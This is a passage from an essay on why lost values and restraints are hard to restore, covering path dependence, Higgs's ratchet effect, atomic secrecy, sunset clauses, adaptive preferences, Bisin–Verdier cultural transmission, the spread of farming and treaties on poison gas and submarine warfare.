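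Institutions and interests can outlast a rivalry partly because political action usually needs many people at once. A campaign to close an exemption office is worth joining only if enough others join, so people avoid causes they expect to fail, and established groups keep an advantage over new ones. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on the largest voluntary associations in American history, most of which had at some point enrolled over 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still that large a century or more after their founding.

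Laws also bind people who dislike them, and the way those people adapt makes the laws harder to change later. Whoever holds authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, so a small advantage in power can become a large one. Failure is hard to recognise in politics, which has no equivalent of a price. A decision's effects can take years to appear, and people tend to fit new information into what they already believe.

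Pierson also argues that politics has few equivalents of the investors whom Liebowitz and Margolis expected to rescue a better technology. A failing agency rarely has a competitor waiting to take over its work. A politician who reforms it faces the disruption before the next election, and a successor gets the credit. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Legislators may also deliberately make an agency hard to change, to protect it from opponents who might win the next election.

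This resistance to change can protect an existing value as well as keep a lost one from returning. If a constitution guarantees a free press and only a very large majority can amend it, a government in a race will find the press hard to silence. Timing matters because the same obstacles protect whatever people write into law first.

Governments can sometimes force a change that a market could not. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, where the main problem was getting everyone to switch together. He doubts that governments will often do the same when switching is itself expensive.

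The sociologist James Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, concentrates on critical junctures, when people choose among several workable arrangements. Afterwards, it becomes steadily harder to return to the point where all of them were available. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars often study what follows a juncture and neglect the juncture itself.

Mahoney also distinguishes four reasons an institution survives, each of which suggests how it might end. If people keep it only because the drawbacks of changing it outweigh the benefits, competition or a more efficient alternative can remove it. If a powerful group protects it, that group has to weaken before the institution can end. If people think it is right, they have to change their minds. If it serves a larger system, it may last until a shock changes what the system needs.

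### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs applied similar reasoning to wars and depressions in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). A government takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up many of them afterwards, but does not return to where it started. He calls this the ratchet effect. His summary for Econlib, an online economics library, includes these figures for government spending as a percentage of national output:

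| Year | United States | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 1920 | 12.1 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| 1937 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 1960 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| 1980 | 31.4 | 43.0 | 60.1 |

US federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to a wartime peak of $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to $2.9 billion in 1925. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 1925 was still about two and a half times its 1916 level. Part of the increase was interest on war debt and payments to veterans, which the government could hardly have stopped.

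The Second World War fits the ratchet less well. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of output in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent in 1948. By 1953 it had risen to about 20 per cent, while American troops were fighting in Korea and the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Much of that increase came from a new rivalry, so it is poor evidence that the government had failed to demobilise after 1945.

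Econlib (2014) quotes a broader criticism by the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks most of the growth in government would have happened without war. Many Western governments were already expanding before 1914. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world.

The table partly supports both views. Between 1913 and 1920 Britain's share doubled while neutral Sweden's barely changed, as Higgs would predict. By 1960 the two countries' shares were nearly equal, which suggests that war sped up growth that would have happened anyway. Sweden is an imperfect comparison, though, because it rearmed heavily during the Second World War and could copy policies from countries that had fought.

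Higgs could answer that spending is the wrong thing to measure. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he argues that no convenient series of numbers tracks growth in a government's scope and power. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. He also thinks that fifteen years of depression and war persuaded many former opponents of big government to accept it. He may be right, but his thesis is hard to test because it rests on powers nobody can count. Even the evidence that can be counted depends on the measure. The Independent Institute reports that the federal workforce grew from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled, so federal employees per person fell by about 30 per cent.

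Some wartime controls ended completely. The US government stopped rationing petrol in August 1945, as soon as Japan announced its surrender, and sugar in 1947. Britain, which was much poorer after the war, rationed meat until 1954. The US Office of Censorship asked newspapers to keep quiet about military matters, including, from 1943, atomic energy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) notes that compliance was voluntary and that the government disbanded the office when the war ended.

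A plausible explanation is that these controls irritated many people and benefited few. Shoppers had to use their ration books every week, and newspaper editors had a reason to object to censorship and could do so in print. Rent control, by contrast, benefited sitting tenants, who would pay more if it ended.

### How nuclear physics lost its openness

In the 1930s nuclear physicists published their discoveries for anyone to read, including colleagues in Germany. When news arrived in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, tried to persuade others to keep research on chain reactions private. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

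Szilard's group proposed that physicists send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Several American laboratories and leading British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, and they might lose the credit and the money to continue if others published first. They had also read a news release that wrongly implied the Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

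Competition for credit kept fission research open, and no laboratory wanted to keep its results secret alone. The war reversed this. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to review American fission papers before publication. Journal editors cooperated, and the government took no part. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and credit to their authors.

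Physicists largely kept that promise. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, listed 18 papers that their authors had voluntarily withheld. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces his letters. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the wartime bomb project's declassification committee, advised caution but told Tate that an article belonged to its author and that neither of them had a legal duty to consult anyone. Many of the papers appeared in the April issue, including the one reporting the discovery of plutonium, which had been held back for five years. Breit's scheme had no permanent staff or budget to defend, and the physicists who ran it had planned for it to end.

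The government's secrecy was much larger. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, compartmentalised it so that people learned only what their work required. He later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at keeping information from journalists, allies and legislators than at catching spies. Even so, project scientists regarded the harshest restrictions as temporary. In February 1946 seven of them, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, signed a statement in favour of releasing whatever would not endanger national security.

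That winter was a critical juncture in Mahoney's sense. Congress was still writing a law on atomic energy when Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, Benjamin Wilson (2021) writes that the law's central category, "restricted data", might never have existed without the leak. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied it to "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and to data on producing nuclear material and using it for power, unless the government had declassified them. The penalties for publishing restricted data included death. Such data were secret from the moment anyone thought of them, whereas most other information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

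In late 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out the design of the atomic bomb from public sources. They had worked on radar during the war, but never on the bomb. Their draft textbook described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. A government official suspected them of seeing secret reports, partly because they knew the word "implosion", and one of them replied that it was in the dictionary. They agreed to drop the section, but 30 or 40 copies of the draft were already circulating.

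### What parity with the Soviet Union restored

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Both rivals now had the basic technology, so keeping the design of the first American bombs from Soviet scientists no longer served much purpose. Yet the test, the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs, and leaks about the proposed hydrogen bomb together defeated efforts by David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to relax secrecy. When the government declassified implosion in 1951, it did so to use the information as evidence against the accused spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. By then the race had moved on to the hydrogen bomb, whose design became the most closely guarded secret.

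More openness came in the mid-1950s, this time because President Eisenhower wanted to promote civilian nuclear power and win friends abroad. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 made it easier to release information. A conference in Geneva the next year produced sixteen volumes of papers, and a second in 1958 produced thirty-three more. According to Jonathan Hunt, a reviewer in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, these releases went well beyond what the post-war reformers had imagined. But officials released the papers because openness had become useful in the rivalry, and that motive did not protect openness on subjects where secrecy was more useful.

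Wellerstein points out that the reasons for secrecy kept changing. Officials first wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, then from the Soviet Union, and later from smaller countries and terrorists. The last reason has a real basis, and parity with the Soviet Union did not weaken it. Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from a contractor in the Netherlands, and his network supplied Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea.

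The US government became more open again after the Cold War. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, renamed the Office of Classification the Office of Declassification. The government disclosed that it had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests, and that doctors in the 1940s had conducted radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent. Wilson reports that officials soon reversed much of this openness in the name of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In a smaller reversal, the government stopped publishing the size of its nuclear stockpile in 2019, after revealing it in 2010, but resumed publication in 2021.

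Openness has therefore been only partly restored. Physicists publish freely about the atomic nucleus, and engineers about most aspects of reactors. The legal category of restricted data still covers weapon designs and much else, most of which Wellerstein thinks people would find impossibly banal. He doubts that any system of international control could have kept the subject open in the 1940s, though two of his reviewers think he dismissed the idea too quickly. His advice for newer technologies is that systems of secrecy are "easier to create than to un-create". Breit's committee is an exception, but it was small and Breit never meant it to last.

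### Making emergency measures expire

A sunset clause makes a measure lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the measure's supporters have to win agreement to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win agreement to repeal it. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to pass any law, and each independently has an even chance of wanting an emergency power to end. Without a sunset clause, the power ends only if all three want it to, which has a probability of 12.5 per cent. With one, the power ends if any of them refuses to renew it, which has a probability of 87.5 per cent.

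Two laws from 1798 show the difference an expiry date can make. During an undeclared naval war with France, the US Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. It lapsed on schedule in March 1801. The Alien Enemies Act, passed the same summer, had no expiry date, and the Trump administration used it to deport Venezuelans in 2025. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Sedition Act expired on the last day of President Adams's term, and its supporters may just not have wanted his successor to use it against them.

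Later emergency powers have usually lasted past their deadlines. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended all 16 twice, then made 14 permanent and renewed the other two. Those two lapsed in March 2020, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

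Britain's Parliament passed a temporary Prevention of Terrorism Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. It kept renewing or replacing the act until 2000, when it passed permanent legislation. Renewal is even easier when the person who holds the power can grant it. A national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and by 2024 presidents had renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 40 times.

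Sunset reviews also seldom end ordinary agencies. Since the late 1970s, Texas legislators have abolished a few dozen agencies outright in several hundred reviews, although they have merged or reorganised many others. Systematic counts for emergency laws are scarce, and the famous cases may not be typical.

The arithmetic above goes wrong mainly because legislators don't decide independently. They all fear being blamed if an attack follows the lapse of a security law, and the agency that uses the law's powers often supplies most of the evidence about whether they work. The Patriot Act's deadlines achieved more once outsiders had evidence of their own. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. When the law behind the programme came up for renewal in 2015, its supporters couldn't extend it unchanged,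 and Congress ended the bulk collection. President Clinton had applied a similar idea to secrecy in 1995 by ordering that most historical records be declassified automatically after 25 years, though restricted data were exempt.

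## When people stop wanting what was lost, or are replaced

Even if no agency or consultancy stops them, the two firms may never bring back their safety test, because fewer people want it each year. Engineers who remember the test get used to working without it, and those who join later have never seen it run.

### Getting used to a loss

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires that shrink to fit what people can get. They shrink without anyone choosing it, because wanting something out of reach is frustrating. Elster contrasted this with the deliberate effort a Stoic or a Buddhist makes to want less.

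He also contrasted adaptation with learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and has learned that he prefers the city, will still prefer it after he moves away. Someone who is adapting prefers whichever place he lives in, so adaptation can reverse when circumstances do.

Stockholm's charge for driving into the city centre shows how quickly opinion can follow a change in circumstances. Fewer than 40 per cent of residents supported the charge before a seven-month trial in 2006. About half supported it after the trial, and around 70 per cent did by 2011. Some residents had probably learned that traffic improved, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole increase.

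If a government made both firms run the test again, many engineers who had dismissed its loss might soon approve of it. But they are unlikely to campaign for its return themselves while they think it isn't worth having.

### Why a minority may teach its values harder

Children have no earlier preference to return to, so a value that has gone out of use survives only if somebody teaches it to them. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) presents a model in which every adult holds one of two values, a or b, and has one child. The parent tries to teach the child their own value. If that fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the population.

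Let q be the share of people who hold value a, and let τa and τb be the chances that parents of each kind succeed in teaching their own value. The share then changes at this rate:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(τa − τb)

A value spreads if the parents who hold it are more successful at passing it on than other parents are. If the success rates never changed, the value with the higher rate would eventually take over completely. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents decide how hard to try. They love their children but judge their children's lives by their own values, so they want their children to share those values. But teaching takes time and money, and parents in a large majority have less reason to do it, because a child who copies a random adult will probably pick up the majority's value anyway.

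*Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) gives a simpler version of the model. Let Va be how much a parent with value a minds having a child who holds b. Teaching makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have copied someone with value b, which happens with probability 1 − q. If each extra bit of success is harder to achieve than the last (a quadratic cost), the parent's best effort is τa = (1 − q)Va. The same rule for parents who hold b gives τb = qVb. The two efforts are equal when q is Va/(Va + Vb), and the population moves towards that share from any mixed starting point.

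Suppose that 10 per cent of the families in the firms' home town still care about testing machines. They mind a good deal if their children don't (Va is 0.6), while the indifferent families mind only slightly if their children do (Vb is 0.2). The careful parents succeed 54 per cent of the time and the indifferent ones 2 per cent. After one generation, almost 15 per cent of the town cares about testing. Careful families become a majority in the seventh generation, and their share keeps rising towards 75 per cent. In this model, a value with few holders can recover, but reaching a majority takes about 175 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

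Bisin and Verdier find that this result also holds when birth rates differ. If careful families have fewer children, the final share is lower but doesn't fall to zero. In the earlier example of selection, the careful firm's share of the business shrank towards nothing because it couldn't make up for slow growth by winning over its rival's employees. Recovery is impossible, however, if q starts at zero, because nobody is left to do the teaching.

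The outcome also changes if parents can't teach the value alone. In a version that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's teaching works only if the child also meets a role model who agrees with it. Parents in a small minority then rarely succeed, so they try less. With the same numbers for Va and Vb, the value dies out if fewer than 25 per cent of people hold it and takes over if more do. In the town, where only 10 per cent of families are careful, carefulness would die out.

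Which version applies probably depends on the value. Parents can teach a prayer at home, but a young engineer learns to respect a safety test mostly by working with people who run it. The evidence for the first version comes largely from religion. *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2004) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, to estimate how strongly Protestants, Catholics and Jews want children who share their faith. In all three groups, the rates at which people married within their religion and passed it on were consistent with a strong preference. Churches and synagogues help those parents, but engineers who miss a discontinued test seldom have a similar institution to help them.

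### East and West Germans after 1990

Germany's division offers a rare chance to measure how quickly people's wishes follow their circumstances. The Allies drew the border in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans on either side wanted from their government, and average incomes on the two sides had been almost identical before the war. For the next 45 years, East Germans lived under a communist state that provided for most of their needs. Reunification in 1990 put everyone under West Germany's system.

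In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006), the economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln studied survey answers from thousands of Germans in 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care. In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say the state should provide all or most of it. About a quarter of the gap arose because the East was poorer and received public money from the rest of Germany. The gap was greatest among people who had lived longest under communism. Depending on the question, it was 21 to 49 points among East Germans born in 1930 or earlier and 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975.

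The gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points in the five years between the surveys. At that pace, it would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and one third to older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

Around three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they may have been the people least in favor of a state that provides everything. Their leaving could explain part of the gap between East and West German views. If it explained the whole gap, the people who stayed should have kept their views after 1990, but many of them changed their minds.

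East and West Germans did not converge at a steady pace. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still expected more of the state. The gap over help for the unemployed was on course to close by about 2025, but at the pace of the previous 15 years, the gaps over the sick, the old and people needing care would take another 98 to 208 years to close. On average, individuals had stopped converging after 2002, and most of the later narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones. Yet on two of the five questions, young adults born in the 1990s to East German parents were significantly more likely to favour the state than those with West German parents, although they had never lived under communism. Being born in the East made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the parents, which fits Bisin and Verdier's emphasis on the family.

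East Germany adopted West Germany's system in 1990, but West German attitudes took years to spread there and still haven't spread completely. If values lost in a technology race behave the same way, rivals could restore a practice decades before most people want it again. When a practice that has lasted 45 years ends, many people should likewise go on wanting it for decades.

### Attitudes that last for centuries

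Some researchers claim that attitudes can survive far longer. *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, compares German towns whose inhabitants massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 with towns where none took place. Almost 600 years later, the towns with massacres had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi party. Many of these towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century and had few or none for generations afterwards. If the finding is right, an attitude can persist after the practice has stopped and the people it concerns are gone. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

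A few hundred towns give such studies far less independent evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring towns resemble each other in religion, wealth and much else. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly tested 27 published studies of this kind by replacing the historical event in each with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In most cases, these patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. The historian Gareth Austin objects that researchers join two distant dates and skip the centuries between them, when the cause may have changed several times. He calls this the "compression of history". Both problems affect the German survey to a lesser degree, since it followed many of the same people and they could remember the regime they had lived under.

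### A window that closes

People's attachment to a value can fade until the value is no longer worth restoring, even if the attachment never disappears. Suppose that when the two firms drop their test, restoring it together would be worth 20 to their employees and switching back would cost 8, for a net gain of 12. But the test takes months to negotiate and the firms always have a machine to ship, so they put it off. The employees' attachment to the test fades by 10 per cent a year.

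After five years, restoring the test is worth 11.8 to them, and the gain is down to 3.8. After eight years the gain is 0.6. After about 8.7 years, restoring the test is worth less to anyone involved than the 8 it costs. Nobody decided against the test, but each year the managers decided to wait, and they lost only 2 by waiting the first year.

The length of the window depends on how fast attachment fades and how much it costs to switch:

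| Change to the example | The window closes after |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 years |
| Switching cost rises 5 per cent a year | 5.9 years |
| A subsidy halves the switching cost | 15.3 years |
| Attachment fades 5 per cent a year | 17.9 years |
| Half the attachment never fades | Never |

In Germany, the East–West gap shrank by the equivalent of 3 to 12 per cent a year between 1997 and 2002, depending on the question, and more slowly after that. The invented rate of 10 per cent is therefore fast, though turnover among engineers is quicker than generational change in a population.

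The last row of the table shows why committed minorities matter. If half of the original attachment belongs to people who keep it and pass it on, restoring the test is always worth at least 10, which is more than it costs. The rising cost in the second row could come from the sale of the laboratory or from repairers and suppliers adapting to sealed machines.

### From foraging to farming

The shift from foraging to farming, which began more than 11,000 years ago in the Middle East, closed a much larger window. In some places it changed what people wanted, and in others farmers replaced the foragers.

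Farming may also have made many people worse off. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The writer Jared Diamond made this view famous in a 1987 essay that called farming the worst mistake in human history. He cited skeletons from Greece and Turkey as evidence that men's average height fell from about 175 centimetres at the end of the last ice age to 160 by 3000 BC, and women's from about 165 to 152. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, the anthropologist George Armelagos and his colleagues compared people who lived before and after a shift to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Defects in tooth enamel, a sign of poor nutrition in childhood, became almost 50 per cent more common, and bone changes linked to anaemia became four times as common. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from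 26 years to 19.

The anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that skeletons are tricky evidence. Disease takes time to mark a bone, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others within days. A growing population also has more children and therefore more child graves, which lowers the average age at death even if nobody's chances of survival have worsened. Farming populations grew, so the drop from 26 to 19 probably overstates the harm.

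Height is also misleading if the farmers descended from different people than the foragers before them. Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues (2022) compared the measured heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected relative to earlier foragers. After the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the difference was about 2.8 centimetres and no longer statistically significant. Farming probably harmed the health of early European farmers, but by less than the 15-centimetre drop in height in Greece and Turkey suggests.

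Farming may also have reduced people's leisure. Mark Dyble and his colleagues (2019) observed how the Agta, a people in the Philippines, spent their days. Those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with about 20 for those who mainly foraged. The comparison is only suggestive, since the modern Agta trade with their neighbours and live on land that farmers haven't taken.

If farming was so unpleasant, its spread needs explaining. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first farmers got only about three fifths as much food from an hour's work as foragers did. But farmland feeds many more people than the same area of wild land, and settled mothers can have children closer together than mothers who must carry infants from camp to camp. Suppose farmers and foragers start out equally numerous, and the number of farmers grows by half a per cent a year while the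 number of foragers stays level. After 600 years, there are about 20 farmers for every forager, even if farmers never attack foragers.

Ancient DNA shows that newcomers largely replaced the foragers in parts of Europe. Farmers whose ancestors came mostly from the Aegean region reached Britain around 4000 BC, and the local foragers left little genetic trace in the later population. Much the same happened in Denmark at about that time, within a few generations.

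Elsewhere, foragers were replaced slowly or not at all. The first farmers in Anatolia and western Iran descended largely from local foragers, so people there changed their way of life without being replaced. In western Germany, a community that lived mainly on fish and game survived for about 2,000 years after farmers arrived nearby, and both groups buried their dead in the same cave.

The genetic record can show who left descendants but not why. Farmers may have killed foragers, infected them, taken the best land or outnumbered them. Most of these possibilities fit Dafoe's theory that groups which decline a useful technology eventually lose out to those that adopt it. The long coexistence in Germany suggests that this can take about 80 generations where foragers live on land that farmers don't want.

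Population growth also trapped the farmers. A valley of 1,000 square kilometres might feed 100 foragers or 5,000 farmers. If the first 100 people to farm there increase by 1 per cent a year, there are 200 of them after 70 years, and half could still return to foraging. After about 400 years the valley is full. Even if everyone then wanted to return to foraging, 98 out of every 100 would have to leave or starve before the rest could do so. Those who remained would also have to relearn how to hunt, with little game left.

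Some farmers did go back to hunting when more land opened up to them. The Cheyenne grew maize in villages on the northern plains of North America until the eighteenth century, when horses let them follow the bison herds. They were few, they lived beside a huge grassland, and horses made hunting far more productive than it had been for their ancestors.

### A loss or a change of mind

Ten years after dropping their test, the managers in the closing-window example would value restoring it at about 7 but would have to give up 8 to do so. They are right to leave it alone by their current standards, but restoring it would still bring a gain of 12 by the standards they held at the start. We can't tell from the arithmetic which standard to use. Bisin and Verdier also acknowledge that it is hard to judge between outcomes when preferences change, unless one starts from some ethical point of view.

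Judging everything by the original standard gives the past too much authority. The decline of religious persecution would count as a loss, because the persecutors would have seen it as one. Judging only by current standards is also a mistake, because any loss would become acceptable if it lasted long enough for people to forget what they had.

Elster's distinction between learning and adaptation helps separate these cases. If engineers stopped wanting the test because ten years of records showed that it caught nothing, they learned something, and their change of mind deserves respect. But if they stopped wanting it because no firm would run it, they adapted, and their contentment is poor evidence that the test was worthless. The firms could find out by running the test on a few machines for a year. If engineers saw it work and still didn't want it, that would be much stronger evidence that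 they had changed their minds.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes and others object that this way of thinking can become condescending. Disabled people often report that they are happy with their lives, and outsiders wrongly dismiss these reports as adaptation. Everyone forms preferences within limits they didn't choose, including the engineers who first valued the test because their employer ran one. So the history of a preference is a reason to check it but not to ignore it, and the people who hold it should have a say in the checking.

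A trial year can't settle the case of farming, because almost nobody alive could try foraging in a world with room for it. Most people today would choose the life that farming made possible, and almost none of them would exist without it, which is a strong reason not to regret farming overall. But the foragers of Denmark left too few descendants for later approval of farming there to count as a change of mind among their own people, and the farmers who replaced them had never shared their way of life.

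## Restraints on weapons that were lost and restored by agreement

People who still want a value that they and their rivals have given up can negotiate to restore it. Governments have done this several times with restraints on warfare. When the First World War began, the main European powers had promised not to fire gas shells at one another, and long-standing custom required a warship to make sure the people aboard a merchant ship were safe before sinking it. Both restraints broke down in the first half of 1915.

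In 1922, diplomats in Washington wrote a treaty that banned poison gas and restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. The treaty never took effect because France would not ratify it, but later treaties repeated the two restraints separately. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe kept the ban on gas, while navies broke the rules on attacking merchant ships within months.

### Poison gas

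In the Hague *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gas. The ban covered only wars among the countries that agreed to it, and it lapsed if any other country joined. No army had such projectiles yet. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant.

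By early 1915 neither side could break through the other's trenches. On 22 April, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Cylinders weren't projectiles, so Germany could claim to have kept its word. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with shells. Britain released chlorine in September, and some drifted back over its own troops. Chemists on both sides then looked for gases that the enemy's masks couldn't stop, including phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine, and mustard gas, which burns the skin.

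By 1918 every major army routinely fired gas shells, and none had gained a lasting advantage from them. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1 per cent of the war's military dead, and injured about a million more. If one army had stopped using gas on its own, its soldiers would still have had to fight in masks, while the enemy's could have taken theirs off. All sides had given up the same restraint and were worse off for it.

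After the First World War, chemical companies and army gas departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks. The companies wanted tariffs, and the departments wanted to avoid being closed. According to Price and Tannenwald, the campaign backfired because it frightened people into seeking a ban. At the Washington conference, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, nevertheless pushed through a complete ban on using it first. Other delegates accepted the ban partly because it seemed only to repeat older promises, and partly because it left their countries free to prepare for gas warfare.

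The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took over the Washington clause and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*). Price and Tannenwald think governments probably wouldn't have agreed to it without the 1899 declaration. Every major army had used gas by 1918, but the declaration still let governments say they were reaffirming a rule instead of inventing one. The Protocol didn't ban making or storing gas, and many governments reserved the right to answer gas with gas, so in effect they promised only not to use it first.

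Neither side used gas as a regular weapon on the battlefields of Europe during the Second World War, though both had large stocks. Germany did murder enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps. Outside Europe, Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use, and requires inspections. More than 190 countries have joined. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. By then, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

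A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention can still hide weapons or make new ones. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin in 2017. The United States has accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops.

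### Usefulness, deterrence and taboo

One explanation for restraint in Europe is that gas was not very useful. It depends on the wind, is hard to transport, and is easier for soldiers to protect themselves against than most modern weapons. These drawbacks made the promise not to use it easier to keep. But Price and Tannenwald point out that military staffs often judged gas worth having. On the Pacific islands, it would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. By their account, the United States did not use it there even though it faced no threat of retaliation.

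Fear of retaliation fits the pattern of violations well, because Ethiopians, Kurds and Syrian rebels had no comparable weapons, and Chinese and Iranian troops had few or none. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies also held back in some wars where the enemy couldn't have retaliated in kind, such as those in Korea and Algeria. They include Vietnam, which is a more doubtful example because American forces used large amounts of tear gas and herbicide there and argued that the Protocol covered neither.

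Price and Tannenwald also ask why retaliation should have been more frightening with gas than with other weapons, since Britain and Germany firebombed each other's cities despite the risk of retaliation. They argue that decades of condemnation had set gas apart, so using it would have been a momentous political step. Condemnation had also kept gas out of normal training and planning, so armies entered the war unprepared to use it, which made it less attractive. If they are right, the taboo worked partly by making gas less useful and retaliation more likely, so evidence that gas was less useful or that states feared retaliation isn't evidence against the taboo.

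The justifications for using gas have changed. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that gas was humane because blinding an enemy for an hour was better than bayoneting him. Italy and Iraq didn't make that argument. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then claimed self-defence while endorsing the general rule against gas.

Price (2013) noted that both sides in Syria denied responsibility for gas attacks, and argued that the reaction to the attack near Damascus was strengthening the taboo. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, an episode of an American history programme, presents his view that the longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it. Syria's later attacks are evidence against his claim that the taboo was getting stronger. A government may deny using gas only to avoid punishment,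 and then go on using it.

The taboo on chemical weapons has also not protected everyone equally. The 1899 promise didn't cover countries that hadn't signed it, and Italy justified its conduct by saying that Ethiopia wasn't a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

Deterrence seems to best explain which victims armies chose, and the taboo seems to best explain why they treated gas differently from fire. Either restraint might have failed if one side had believed that gas would win the war.

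### Submarines and merchant ships

Before 1914 a warship was allowed to stop and search an enemy merchant ship, but could sink it only after moving its crew and passengers to safety. Submarines could hardly do this, because they had no room for survivors and were slow, fragile and easy to hit on the surface. Britain made surfacing more dangerous by arming merchant ships and sending out warships disguised as freighters.

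In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. In May one of its submarines sank the liner Lusitania, killing almost 1,200 people. American protests led Germany to limit the campaign, but it dropped the limits in February 1917, hoping to starve Britain into surrender. The United States entered the war two months later.

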